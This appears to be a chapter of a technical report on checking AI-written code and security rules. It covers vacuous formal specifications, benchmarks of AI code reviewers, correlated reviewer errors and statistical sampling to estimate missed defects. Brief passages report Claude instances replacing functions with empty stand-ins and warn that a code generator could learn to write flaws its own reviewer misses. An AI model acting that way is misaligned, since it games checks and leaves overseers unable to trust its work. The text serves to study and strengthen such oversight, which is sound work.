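A verifier can also accept nearly every program while proving little about them. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used a method from an earlier study to have Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny programs for 164 short tasks, ten times each. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no `ensures` clause. Dafny proved basic properties of these programs, such as that they eventually stop, but had no general statement about the answer to prove. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had an `ensures` clause that referred to a separate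 specification. The share of useful proofs may be higher, because a clause can state something useful without such a reference.

Vempaty and colleagues' own system rejects any program without this reference. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs on one set of tasks and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. A likely reason is that some specifications misdescribed the task.

A model that sees the code while writing the specification may copy the code's mistakes, much as it does when writing tests. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined cases in which a faulty program passed verification against a model's specification. In more than half of these cases, the faulty code had misled the model; in the rest, the specification was merely weak. For GPT-5.5, the code had misled the model in 82% of such cases. Most specifications did not let the faulty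 program through, but many of those were unusable for other reasons.

A specification can also leave out the real threat. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the cryptography company Succinct reports that Claude sometimes defined attackers who knew less than real ones would, so the theorem held only against weak attackers. Claude also confused the order of "for every" and "there is", which can turn "every door has a key that opens it" into "one key opens every door". Both errors were easy for a reader to miss. Succinct recommends that people write the definitions by hand and leave only the proofs to the model.

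If a model also describes the program mathematically, that description needs checking. Tolmach and Klaus report that when researchers asked Claude for a mathematical description of Etcd, a database, it returned essentially the one in the original paper on Etcd's algorithm. They say this description had little to do with Etcd's own code. Anthropic and Theorem avoided this problem by generating their theorems mechanically from the compiled program.

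Several automatic checks can help the reader. A solver can search for an input that satisfies the assumptions, and it would find none for `level < 1 && level > 5`. A scan that takes under 10 milliseconds can find programs with no `ensures` clause. A team can also check whether the specification rejects wrong answers or programs with planted faults. This check, which is mutation testing applied to specifications, would show that the clause `admin ==> ok` is too weak because it accepts both `< 3` and `<= 3`.

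Google DeepMind used real faults in this way when it verified code for Signal, the protocol that protects messages in several popular apps. *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) reports that older versions with known vulnerabilities failed verification. This is good evidence that the specifications were not vacuous and ruled out those particular flaws.

Mathematical proof still left people with a lot to read. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports 6.5 million lines of proof. These rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions that nothing else checks. One expert reading 200 lines an hour would need 130 hours to read those 26,000 lines. According to DeepMind, experts reviewed every specification, and AI agents selected a further 1% of the codebase for a second look.

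### Why phishing has no formula

A firewall's specification can refer to addresses and ports, because these determine which packets the company wants to let through. Nobody can write such a specification for "this rule catches phishing". An email asking someone to confirm an address for a delayed parcel is honest if the courier sent it and phishing if a thief did. The difference is the sender's intention, and a formula can refer only to evidence of it, such as the sender's domain or a link's destination, much of which attackers can change.

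Any formula for phishing would therefore be a guess at what phishing looks like, and so is the rule itself. A proof that the rule matches the formula would show only that the two guesses match. Keles similarly argues that, for software in general, correctness becomes harder to define mathematically the closer a program is to its users.

Solvers can still answer narrower questions about detection rules. For the PowerShell rule, a team could list the spellings of `-EncodedCommand` that PowerShell accepts and ask the solver for one that the rule misses. The solver would return `-enc`, but only if the team had included it.

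A solver can compare two rules without a list. When an analyst adds an exclusion, the solver can produce an event that the old rule would catch and the new one would miss, such as an attacker running a tool named `backup.exe`. The analyst can then decide whether to accept that gap. The same comparison can check a rule that a model has converted for another SIEM, as long as the formulas reflect how each SIEM names its fields and compares text.

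## AI models as reviewers

An AI reviewer can check a change without the formal specification a proof needs or the expected answer a test needs. It reads the change much as a colleague would and can object to anything that looks wrong, including faults nobody thought to specify. A review takes minutes and costs a few dollars. But the objections may be mistaken, and if there are none, it is hard to know whether the change is sound or the reviewer missed something. If the same model wrote the change, it may miss a fault in review for the same reason it missed it when writing.

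Almost all the measurements so far concern program code, so they are only a rough guide to reviews of detection rules and access settings.

### How a reviewing agent works

Early AI reviewers usually received only the diff, the lines that a change adds and removes. A reviewing agent gets a copy of the whole project and can search it and run programs. Suppose a change to the earlier access check replaces `level < 3` with `level <= 3`, under the title "Simplify permission check". The agent first reads the diff and the file's recent history. It then searches the project for code that calls the function and for any document or test that mentions sensitivity levels. If it finds a policy limiting support staff to records below level 3, it can confirm the fault by reading further or by running the function on a level 3 record. It checks anything else that looks doubtful in the same way, then lists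 its findings, most severe first.

A reviewer that sees only the diff cannot find that policy. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI built its code reviewer. GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it had access to the full project and could run code.

In practice, agents mostly read and search. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, logged the actions of ten models. Reading files took up 39% of their turns, searching 36% and running code 8%. Review length varied by model, with a median of 17 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol and 35 for Claude Opus 5. On one task, Claude Opus 5 installed development tools and built a small program to prove that a file was missing from the published product.

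### How many bugs agents find

Those logs come from CRBugBench, a benchmark that Yang and colleagues built at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft. It uses bugs that people confirmed by fixing them. Older benchmarks compared an agent's comments with those of human reviewers, which penalised the agent for noticing something the reviewers had overlooked.

Half of the 1,000 public tasks contain a bug that a human reviewer pointed out before the change was merged, and the rest contain a bug that people reported only after merging. To find the change that introduced each of these later-reported bugs, the researchers looked up which earlier change had last modified the lines that the fix altered. They used language models to filter out doubtful cases, then checked 40 of the remaining bugs by hand and judged 37 valid. The public tasks come from 98 open-source projects, and another 800 tasks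 come from two very large private code collections at one company.

In each task the agent received the project as it stood at the time, along with the change, its title and its description. The researchers removed all later history, which could have revealed the fix, and did not tell the agent that there was a bug. Three models from different companies then voted on whether any of the agent's findings matched the known bug. The researchers also judged 40 of the reviews themselves and agreed almost perfectly with the models.

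Claude Opus 5 did best, naming 71.9% of the known bugs in its top five findings. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, named 47.7%. A review by Claude Opus 5 cost $2.97 and took 9.8 minutes on average. The model found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging and 64.2% of those that came to light later, so the bugs that people miss tend to be harder for the model too. Adding its findings to those of the human reviewers would still have raised the share of the benchmark's bugs caught from 50% to 82.1%.

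These percentages leave out bugs that nobody has found. If agents also tend to miss those, their recall on all bugs is lower than 71.9%.

Agents' recall was up to 25.5% lower on the private code than on the public projects. The figure is probably in percentage points, since the paper reports its other gains and losses that way. A drop of that size would leave Claude Opus 5 with a recall of about 46%, or about 54% if the figure is relative. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the private collections were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the public projects, but this explained only a fifth of the gap. Models may also have seen some of the public projects' fixes in training, which was impossible for the private code. A security team's own rules and settings are also private, and much of what makes them right or wrong is not in any diff.

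### Where agents fail

Yang and colleagues used a regression to separate the factors that make a bug hard to catch. The odds that an agent caught a bug were 2.6 times as high when the bug was visible in the diff as when catching it required other knowledge. Agents did worse on large changes and on changes that mixed several kinds of file. They did better on severe bugs than on minor ones.

They also had about half the odds of catching a new fault in a bug fix as in a change that adds a feature. The researchers suggest that agents concentrate on whether the fix works and overlook what else it breaks. This weakness affects reviews of security patches, which are all bug fixes.

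Six leading models opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of reviews and commented on that file in 80.2%, but diagnosed the bug correctly in only 56.2%. Better search tools would therefore help them less than a better understanding of what the code should do.

Agents also accept what they are told about a change. In a task from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the change description both stated what it was meant to do, although the code did something else. In a task from Elasticsearch, a search engine, Claude Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it.

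This weakness matters more when AI writes the changes, because the same model often writes the description. If the model wrongly treats support staff as allowed to open level 3 records, its code and description will agree, and the reviewer will read a confident explanation of the wrong rule. A malicious contributor could also write a deliberately misleading description.

### Better instructions or more agents

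A team with money to spend on reviews can try to improve them in several ways. Yang and colleagues compared these using GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures below are averages over bugs found before and after merging:

| Method | Known bugs in top five findings | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 57.3% | $1.77 |
| Instructions to be comprehensive | 62.7% | $1.59 |
| A second agent improves the first review | 59.6% | $3.62 |
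| One agent delegates to others | 58.5% | $6.44 |
| Three reviews merged, same model | 60.8% | $6.31 |
| Three reviews merged, different models | 59.8% | $6.24 |
| Five reviews merged, same model | 62.0% | $9.77 |

Changing the instructions improved results more than any team of agents did, and it cost less than the standard review. The standard instructions encourage the model to report only important findings, so it may discard a real bug it has noticed. With the new instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 5.8 points at 10% higher cost. Claude Opus 5, which already listed about six findings per review, gained nothing. Raising the effort setting of GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, from low to maximum increased its recall from about 36% to 57%, at 23 times the cost.

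CRBugBench doesn't count false alarms, but someone has to check every finding. With the comprehensive instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol listed 4.6 findings per review instead of 3.1. Over 100 reviews, that adds 150 findings to check, while about five more known bugs appear among the top five findings in each review. Some of the other additional findings may be real bugs that nobody recorded, but other studies suggest that many are not. *CR-Bench*, a smaller benchmark, found that agents told to look for every hidden issue can produce so much noise that the real issues are hard to find. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that more elaborate prompts can make models criticise correct code more often.

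### OpenAI's reviewer and the meaning of a clean review

OpenAI chose to have its reviewer report fewer bugs in order to raise fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues want it to make the comments that maximise this quantity:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose fixing a bug after release would take 20 hours, checking a review comment takes half an hour, and a false alarm wastes the equivalent of another hour in lost time and trust. If the AI reviewer estimates a 10% chance that the bug is real, posting the comment saves an expected 0.1 × 20 − 0.5 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.6 hours. At 5%, posting it loses an expected 0.45 hours. The reviewer should therefore comment only when its estimate is above the break-even point of about 7%.

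If the bug could let an attacker into the company's network and take up 1,000 hours, a comment would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.15%. A reviewer tuned for ordinary bugs may therefore leave out a possible bug that a security team would want to know about. Teams can instruct OpenAI's reviewer to report less certain problems, and they probably should for code that handles passwords or untrusted input.

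The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors changed their code in response to 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written changes. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer remains about as effective on Codex's code as on human-written code, even though it and Codex use the same underlying model.

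It is weak evidence on that point because these figures describe only comments that the reviewer made. A bug that both the generator and the reviewer miss produces no comment, so it doesn't affect the response rate.

In another, more worrying OpenAI experiment, Trębacz and colleagues cut the reviewer's reasoning budget and measured how many known issues it still found. Its recall was lower on Codex-written code than on human-written code, and fell faster on Codex-written code as the budget shrank. The known issues were ones that an earlier review model had raised and people had confirmed, so this test, too, probably contained few bugs that AI reviewers persistently miss.

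The reviewer made no comment on the other 64% of Codex's changes. Some changes that pass without comment may still be defective. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are defective, and a reviewer with 71.9% recall flags 36 of them and also comments on 300 of the sound ones. Of the 664 changes that pass without comment, 14 are defective, so a clean review lowers the risk of a defect from 5% to about 2%. With recall of 46%, the lower estimate for private code, 27 of the 677 clean changes are defective, so the risk falls only to 4%.

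Some developers have started to treat a clean review as a guarantee, which Trębacz and colleagues warn teams not to do. Yang and colleagues would let agents approve changes unsupervised only when the changes are narrow and low-stakes.

### When two reviewers miss the same bugs

Adding a second AI reviewer helps only if it catches bugs the first one misses. Suppose the first reviewer catches 71.9% of 500 defective changes, leaving about 140. If a second reviewer has the same recall and misses bugs independently of the first, about 40 remain. If it misses exactly the same bugs, all 140 remain, and they have now passed two reviews.

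Most pairs will fall somewhere in between. If each reviewer misses a share m of the bugs, and r is the correlation between their misses, then:

share missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

Here m is 0.281. When r is 0, the reviewers are independent and both miss 7.9% of the bugs, or 40 of the 500. When r is 1, they both miss 28.1%, or 140. When r is 0.5, they both miss 90.

An experiment in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) gives a rough value for r. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. A new session of the same model, with no memory of the first, found 56 of the 150 errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 of those 56. Neither found the remaining 65, compared with an expected 54 if their misses had been independent. The correlation is about 0.31, which would leave about 70 defective changes in the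 example above.

Capture-recapture, the method for estimating missed attacks from two overlapping lists, would have greatly underestimated the number of missed errors here. It gives a total of 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102 errors, which would leave 17 that neither reviewer found, when there were actually 65.

The mixed pair still found more of the errors than two new sessions of Claude Opus 4.6 did (56.7% versus 42.7%). But two reviews by GPT-5.4 came close enough to the mixed pair that chance could explain the difference, so the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer, whoever made it. Asking Claude for a second review in the same conversation was the worst option, finding fewer errors and raising more false alarms than a review in a new session.

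Gaps in the other models' knowledge also caused about 9% of their false alarms, most often objections that some tool or feature did not exist. The exact figures deserve little weight because Song matched findings to errors with an unaudited program and could not verify the original records of Claude's reviews.

On CRBugBench, however, mixing models did not help. The merged review from the three different reviewers in the table above missed 40% of the bugs, slightly more than when all three reviews came from the same model. If the three reviewers had missed bugs independently, all three would have missed only about 8% of them. The agent that merged the reviews may be part of the problem, because it could have thrown out correct findings.

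Shared errors are easier to measure in multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, according to Song, compared with the 33% expected from picking at random among three wrong options. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so if a team replaces two mediocre reviewers with two excellent ones, each may catch more problems, but their errors may be less independent.

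In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, however. Confidence is not a reliable way to screen out wrong answers either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found, in a small sample, that GPT and Claude models were often confident in the wrong answers they shared.

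The voting result comes from exam questions rather than code reviews, but it is useful for anyone combining reviewers. A team that acts only on findings most reviewers agree on will discard bugs that only one reviewer caught. Following up every finding keeps those bugs but means investigating more false alarms.

### A capable reviewer or a different one

A second model can also do harm if it is allowed to rewrite the code. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, gave 116 programming puzzles to Claude Opus 4.7 and to Codex running GPT-5.5. Each model then reviewed its own solutions and the other's, and submitted a final version without running any code. The table gives the share of puzzles solved:

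| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Claude reviewed Codex's solutions, it repaired 26 that had failed and broke five that had worked. When Codex reviewed Claude's, it repaired three and broke 13. Codex gained a good deal from reviewing its own work, so a second look by the same model can help. But having Claude review Codex's work cost 44 cents a puzzle, while Claude alone cost 23 cents and solved slightly more.

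A team choosing a reviewer should therefore consider how capable a model is before considering how much it differs from the model that wrote the code. The team should also rerun the tests after any change the reviewer makes. Doing so would have exposed at least some of the broken solutions.

### Models that favour their own work

A reviewing model misses particular bugs when it shares a blind spot with the model that produced the work. Separately, a model that rates its own output too highly can misjudge it even when it is able to detect the faults.

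*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models and found that more capable ones were no less prone to this bias and sometimes more so, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

Models can also judge human-written code too harshly. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a study by Crupi and colleagues in which AI judges underestimated the correctness of Java and Python written by humans. If a company used such a judge to choose between a human's patch and a model's, both biases would push it towards the model's.

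These biases are most relevant when a model grades or ranks work. They may matter less when it looks for bugs, since a specific claim about a specific line depends less on preference. In Song's experiment, new sessions of Claude Opus 4.6 had the best balance of precision and recall on code Claude had written, but did worse than other companies' models on tutorials Claude had written. The experiment used only ten pieces of each kind, so these results could easily be due to chance.

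### Whether refuting code is easier than writing it

OpenAI's reviewer shares a model with the generator, so their errors may be correlated. Trębacz and colleagues argue that the reviewer can still be useful because refuting a change can take much less computation than writing one. A model may have to search widely and get every part right to write a correct change, but it can refute one by finding a single case where the change fails. In their budget experiment, the reviewer found a large share of the known severe issues using a small fraction of the tokens (units of text) that the generator used.

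This is a good reason to expect a model to catch its own slips, such as a forgotten case in a long function. During the rewrite of Bun, instances of Claude caught another instance replacing functions with empty stand-ins. The argument is weaker for misunderstandings. If a model hasn't learned that PowerShell accepts the abbreviation `-enc`, rereading a detection rule won't reveal that the rule omits it. CRBugBench's agents had the faulty file open in nearly every review but often failed to recognise the bug.

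In addition, checking a change is easier than writing it only when there is a fault to find. One failing case is enough to show that a change is wrong, but a reviewer who finds none still has not shown that it is correct. The Qwen Team's argument that checking code has become harder than writing it therefore does not contradict OpenAI's claim.

In a talk on the same work, Trębacz (2025) also warns that a generator could learn to write code with flaws that its own reviewer misses. OpenAI checks for this by comparing how often the reviewer makes useful comments on Codex's code and on code written by people. This comparison would reveal a sharp drop in useful comments, but differences between the kinds of changes Codex and people make could hide a gradual one.

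Running the code gives a reviewer evidence that doesn't depend on either model's judgement. If the reviewer turns a suspicion into a failing test, a person can run the test and then only has to decide whether the expected result is right. Without a test, even experts struggle to judge the reviewer's comments. Trębacz recalls dismissing one as wrong, then discovering after an hour on the code that the comment was right.

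## Reviewing a sample and inferring the rest

A team that has run its artifacts through tests, proofs and AI reviewers still doesn't know how many of those that passed are defective. It can estimate the number by having experts read a random sample of them. The sample has to be random so that defective artifacts are as likely to be picked as sound ones. Reading the first few hundred artifacts, or the ones that look interesting, doesn't ensure this.

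### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

With acceptance sampling, which factories have long used to inspect deliveries of parts, a team decides whether to accept a whole batch by having experts read a sample of it. Before they read anything, the team sets the sample size and the maximum number of defects it will allow. If the experts find more defects than that, the team rejects the batch. Otherwise, it releases everything except the defective items they found.

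Suppose a model that writes 1,000 artifacts a day hands over 10,000 after two working weeks. The team can live with 1% of them being defective, but not with 5%. It draws 100 at random, a day's reading for five experts, and permits two defects. If the defect rate is p, the chance that the team accepts the batch is the chance of finding zero, one or two defects:

P(accept) = (1 − p)^100 + 100p(1 − p)^99 + 4,950p²(1 − p)^98

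The team can make two kinds of mistake. It may reject a tolerable batch because the sample happened to contain too many of the defects, or accept a bad batch because the sample happened to contain too few. Permitting fewer defects makes one mistake rarer and the other more common, while a larger sample can reduce both:

| Sample size | Defects permitted | Chance of rejecting a batch with 1% defects | Chance of accepting a batch with 5% defects |
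|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 8% | 12% |
| 100 | 0 | 63% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 7 | 1% | 2% |

The size of the batch barely affects these figures as long as the sample is a small part of it. A sample of 100 is about as informative for a batch of a million as for a batch of 10,000, so sampling takes less review work per artifact as output grows.

The team has to stick to its acceptance rule. If it draws a new sample from the same batch after each failure, up to three samples in all, it will accept a batch with 5% defects 31% of the time. After a rejection, the team can send the batch back to the model with a list of the defects the experts found. The revised batch needs a new sample, since the model may have repaired only those defects.

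### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the experts read 300 artifacts and find no defects. If the defect rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^300 = 0.05
300 × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/300 = 1%
```

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The same steps give a limit of about 3/n for any clean sample of n items, which statisticians call the rule of three. For the earlier example of a rule that raised no alerts in 30 days of logs, the limit is 3/30, or one alert every ten days.

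In a batch of 10,000, a limit of 1% allows about 100 bad artifacts. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the experts would have to read 3,000 artifacts without finding a defect, which would take five people six weeks.

Even a low upper limit on the failure rate can allow many failures at a large enough scale. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak, a trick for bypassing a model's safeguards, that fails thousands of times in testing but works after perhaps a million attempts in real use. By the rule of three, 3,000 failed attempts are compatible with a success rate as high as one in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 successes in a million attempts.

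### Rare faults and copied faults

If 5 of 10,000 artifacts are bad, each has a 97% chance of being left out of a sample of 300. The chance that the sample includes at least one bad artifact is 1 − 0.97^5, or about 14%. To raise that to 95%, the experts would have to read about 4,500 artifacts, nearly half the batch.

Suppose each of the five is a firewall setting that exposes a customer database. The batch's defect rate is 0.05%, far below the 1% that the team tolerates, so the team could accept the batch and release all five while following its plan correctly. Acceptance sampling limits the number of defects, regardless of how much damage each one does. If a company can't tolerate a fault even once, it needs a check that runs on every artifact, such as using a solver to determine whether outsiders can reach the database.

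Sampling is much better at catching a fault that a template has copied through the batch. Suppose the 10,000 artifacts are detection rules from 20 templates, 500 from each, and one template looks for `-EncodedCommand` but not `-enc`. A random sample of 300 would contain about 15 faulty rules, and its chance of containing none is less than one in a million. Correcting the template then repairs all 500. But an expert who doesn't know about `-enc` will approve all 15.

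Copied faults do cause trouble if the team saves effort by reading many rules from a few templates. Reading 100 rules from each of three templates reveals a lot about those three and nothing about the other 17. If the team chose the three at random, it can work out how many independently drawn rules its 300 are worth:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of rules read, m is the number read from each template, and r is the correlation between defects in rules from the same template. If a bad template makes every rule it produces defective, r is 1 and the 300 rules give only as much information as three independent rules. If r is 0.1, they give as much as about 28, and the upper limit on the defect rate after a sample with no defects is about 11%, instead of the 1% for 300 independent rules.

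Testing one rule from each template takes only 20 tests and catches any fault that affects all of a template's rules. For example, one workaround broke all eight of Maiorano's rules for web attacks, so replaying an attack against any one of them would probably have exposed it. The team has to repeat the test whenever someone edits a template, because earlier results are no evidence about the edited version.

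### Sampling each group separately

Testing one rule from each template is a simple form of stratified sampling, in which a team divides a batch into groups and draws a random sample from each. The team can then read more of the artifacts that could do the most damage.

Suppose the batch contains 9,000 detection rules and 1,000 firewall changes. An ordinary random sample of 300 would include about 30 firewall changes. Even if all 30 were sound, the upper limit on the share of bad firewall changes would be 10%, or 100 changes. If the experts instead read 150 of each kind and find no bad ones, that limit falls to 2%, or 20 changes, but the limit for detection rules rises from 1.1% to 2%.

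To estimate the defect rate of the whole batch, the team weights each group's rate by the group's share of the batch. If the experts find six defects among the 150 rules (4%) and three among the 150 firewall changes (2%), the estimate is:

0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 2% = 3.8%

Dividing the nine defects by 300 gives 3%, which is too low because firewall changes make up half the sample but only a tenth of the batch.

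### Sampling what a filter passed over

Lawyers developed elusion samples for lawsuits in which each side has to hand over the documents relevant to the case. When there are too many documents to read, software sorts them and the lawyers read those it marks as likely to be relevant. They then read a random sample of the rest, the elusion sample, to estimate how many relevant documents the software missed.

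A security team can do the same with an AI reviewer. Suppose the reviewer flags 600 of 10,000 artifacts, and experts confirm that 400 of these are defective. The experts then read 300 of the 9,400 that it passed and find three defects:

```
elusion rate   = 3 / 300         = 1%
missed defects = 1% × 9,400      = 94
recall         = 400 / (400 + 94) = 81%
```

This estimate is rough because it is based on only three defects. The 95% interval for the elusion rate is 0.2% to 2.9%, so the reviewer's recall could be anywhere from 60% to 95%.

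A low elusion rate can be misleading on its own. If 1% of a batch is defective, a filter that flags nothing has an elusion rate of 1%, but its recall is zero.

The earlier detection rule missed 10 attack events among the 99,900 that raised no alert. An elusion sample of 300 of those events would include at least one of the 10 only 3% of the time. Lawyers usually have an easier task, because relevant documents tend to be more common than attacks and the people who wrote them weren't trying to evade the software.

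### Using a classifier to choose what to read

A classifier can direct experts to the artifacts most likely to be bad. OpenAI's LASER system (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) picks out high-value data for evaluating the safety of the company's models. It combines reasoning models with logistic classifiers, simple statistical models that turn an item's features into a probability. The embeddings in the name are lists of numbers like those RuleGenie compares to find duplicate rules.

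A security team could apply the same idea to its own artifacts:

1. A reasoning model examines a few hundred artifacts and labels each one sound or defective.
2. A logistic classifier learns from those labels and gives every artifact in the batch a probability of being defective.
3. The reasoning model examines the artifacts with the highest probabilities, and the classifier learns from the new labels.
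4. After several rounds, experts read a sample that favours artifacts with high probabilities.

Suppose this process puts 500 of the 10,000 artifacts in a high-risk group, and that group contains four of the batch's five bad artifacts. The experts read 250 artifacts from that group and 50 from the other 9,500. They still read 300, but their chance of finding at least one bad artifact rises from 14% to 94%.

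This sample contains a much higher share of bad artifacts than the batch does, so the team can't use its raw defect rate. It has to count each defect in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. The experts read one in two of the high-risk artifacts, so a defect there counts as two. They read one in 190 of the rest, so a defect there counts as 190:

estimated defects = 2 × (defects found in the high-risk group) + 190 × (defects found in the rest)

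Over many samples, this estimate averages five, the correct number. A single sample will usually give about four, because the experts are unlikely to read the one bad artifact outside the high-risk group. In about one sample in 190, they will read it, and the estimate will jump to nearly 200.

Researchers use the same weighting, called importance sampling, to estimate how often a language model produces a rare output. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* samples from inputs that make the output much more likely, then re-weights the results to match the original inputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* changes the model instead of the inputs. It uses unsafe versions of a model, which give harmful answers more often, and matches the estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities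 of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas an ordinary sample of 500 answers would contain at least one such output only about 5% of the time.

For a security team, the main risk is that the classifier learns only from faults that the reasoning model detects. If that model misses the same kinds of fault as the generator, the classifier will give artifacts with those faults low probabilities. If all five bad artifacts were in the low-risk group, the experts would have a less than 3% chance of reading at least one, compared with 14% for a plain random sample. The team should therefore keep a substantial random sample alongside the guided one.

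### Many AI labels and a few human ones

An AI judge can read far more than people can. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take conversations that people had with an earlier model, have a new model write the next reply, and use these replies to estimate how often the new model will misbehave after release. In one test, OpenAI drew about 100,000 conversations at random from WildChat, a public collection. Five models each wrote new replies, and a judge powered by GPT-5 Thinking graded them for 19 kinds of misbehaviour.

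If a judge found no failures in 100,000 replies, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.003%, provided the judge made no mistakes. But a judge that wrongly flags one reply in 1,000 would report about 100 failures even if there were none.

Prediction-powered inference corrects for such mistakes. The AI labels the whole batch, experts label a small random sample, and the team uses the difference between their labels in the sample to adjust the AI's figure for the batch:

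estimate = AI's rate in the batch + (experts' rate in the sample − AI's rate in the sample)

Suppose an AI reviewer marks 500 of 10,000 artifacts (5%) as defective. Experts then read a random sample of 300, of which the AI had marked 18 (6%). They judge 15 (5%) to be defective, including 13 that the AI had marked and two that it had missed. Correcting the AI's rate for the whole batch by the difference between the two rates in the sample gives an estimate of 5% + (5% − 6%) = 4%, or 400 defective artifacts. The experts' labels alone would give 5%, which is probably a little high because their sample happened to contain a larger share of AI-marked artifacts than the batch does.

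The 95% interval runs from about 2.2% to 5.8%, compared with 2.5% to 7.5% using the experts' labels alone. Without the AI's labels, the experts would need to read nearly 600 artifacts to get an interval that narrow.

How much the AI's labels help depends on how often they match the experts'. In this example, the AI and the experts disagreed on seven of the 300 artifacts. If they had disagreed on 18, the interval would have been wider than with the experts' labels alone. Refined versions of the method prevent this by giving the AI's labels less weight when they are poor.

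Even if the AI reviewer shares all the generator's blind spots, the estimate will be right on average, because experts read a random sample that can include artifacts the AI wrongly passed. This assumes that the experts' labels are correct, although a team that has measured its experts' error rates can adjust for them. The method doesn't solve the problem of rare faults. If the AI misses all five bad artifacts in a batch of 10,000 and experts read 300, there is a 14% chance that they read at least one of the five. Otherwise, the estimate can't reflect them.

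### Anthropic's projection of 3,900 severe vulnerabilities

In Project Glasswing, Anthropic inferred the quality of a large batch of vulnerability reports from its experts' reviews. The programme uses Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software before attackers have models as capable. By May 2026, Anthropic had used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026). The model reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical.

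Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. Anthropic applied the 62.4% to all 6,202 and projected nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities:

6,202 × 1,094 / 1,752 = 3,873

If the 1,752 were a random sample, this estimate would be precise, with a 95% interval of about 3,750 to 3,990. But Anthropic does not say how it chose the findings it had assessed. The 62.4% figure is probably too high if the firms began with findings that were easy to reproduce, and may be too low if they began with well-audited projects, where a report is more likely to be mistaken.

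The count of 1,094 confirmed vulnerabilities doesn't depend on how Anthropic chose the sample. The other 2,800 or so are a projection of how many more experts would confirm among 4,450 findings that nobody had yet assessed. If experts confirmed only 40% of those as high or critical, the total would be about 2,870. Experts could have estimated the total to within about 250 either way by assessing a random sample of 300 of the 4,450.

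Even a random sample of findings would measure only the model's precision. The 90.6% does not measure how many vulnerabilities the model missed in the same projects. Experts could estimate how many it missed by examining randomly chosen code in which it found nothing, or by using capture-recapture to compare its findings with those of independent researchers.

The projection also leaves out any severe flaws among the 16,817 findings that the model rated medium or low. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), outside firms had by then reviewed 1,900 findings of all severities. That leaves about 150 reviews for the lower-rated findings, or roughly 1% of them.

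### The figures in November

Anthropic's (2026) disclosure dashboard has newer figures, which cover findings of all severities. For May, Openwall (2026) quotes the dashboard's totals for reports and patches, and Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* gives the split between reviewed and unreviewed reports.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
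| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The change between the two dates partly tests the May figures. The firms reviewed 4,476 more findings and judged about 96% of them real. If they had reviewed the most convincing findings first, the rate would probably have fallen. The high rate is fairly good evidence that most of the model's findings are real, although the later reviews may include findings from newer models.

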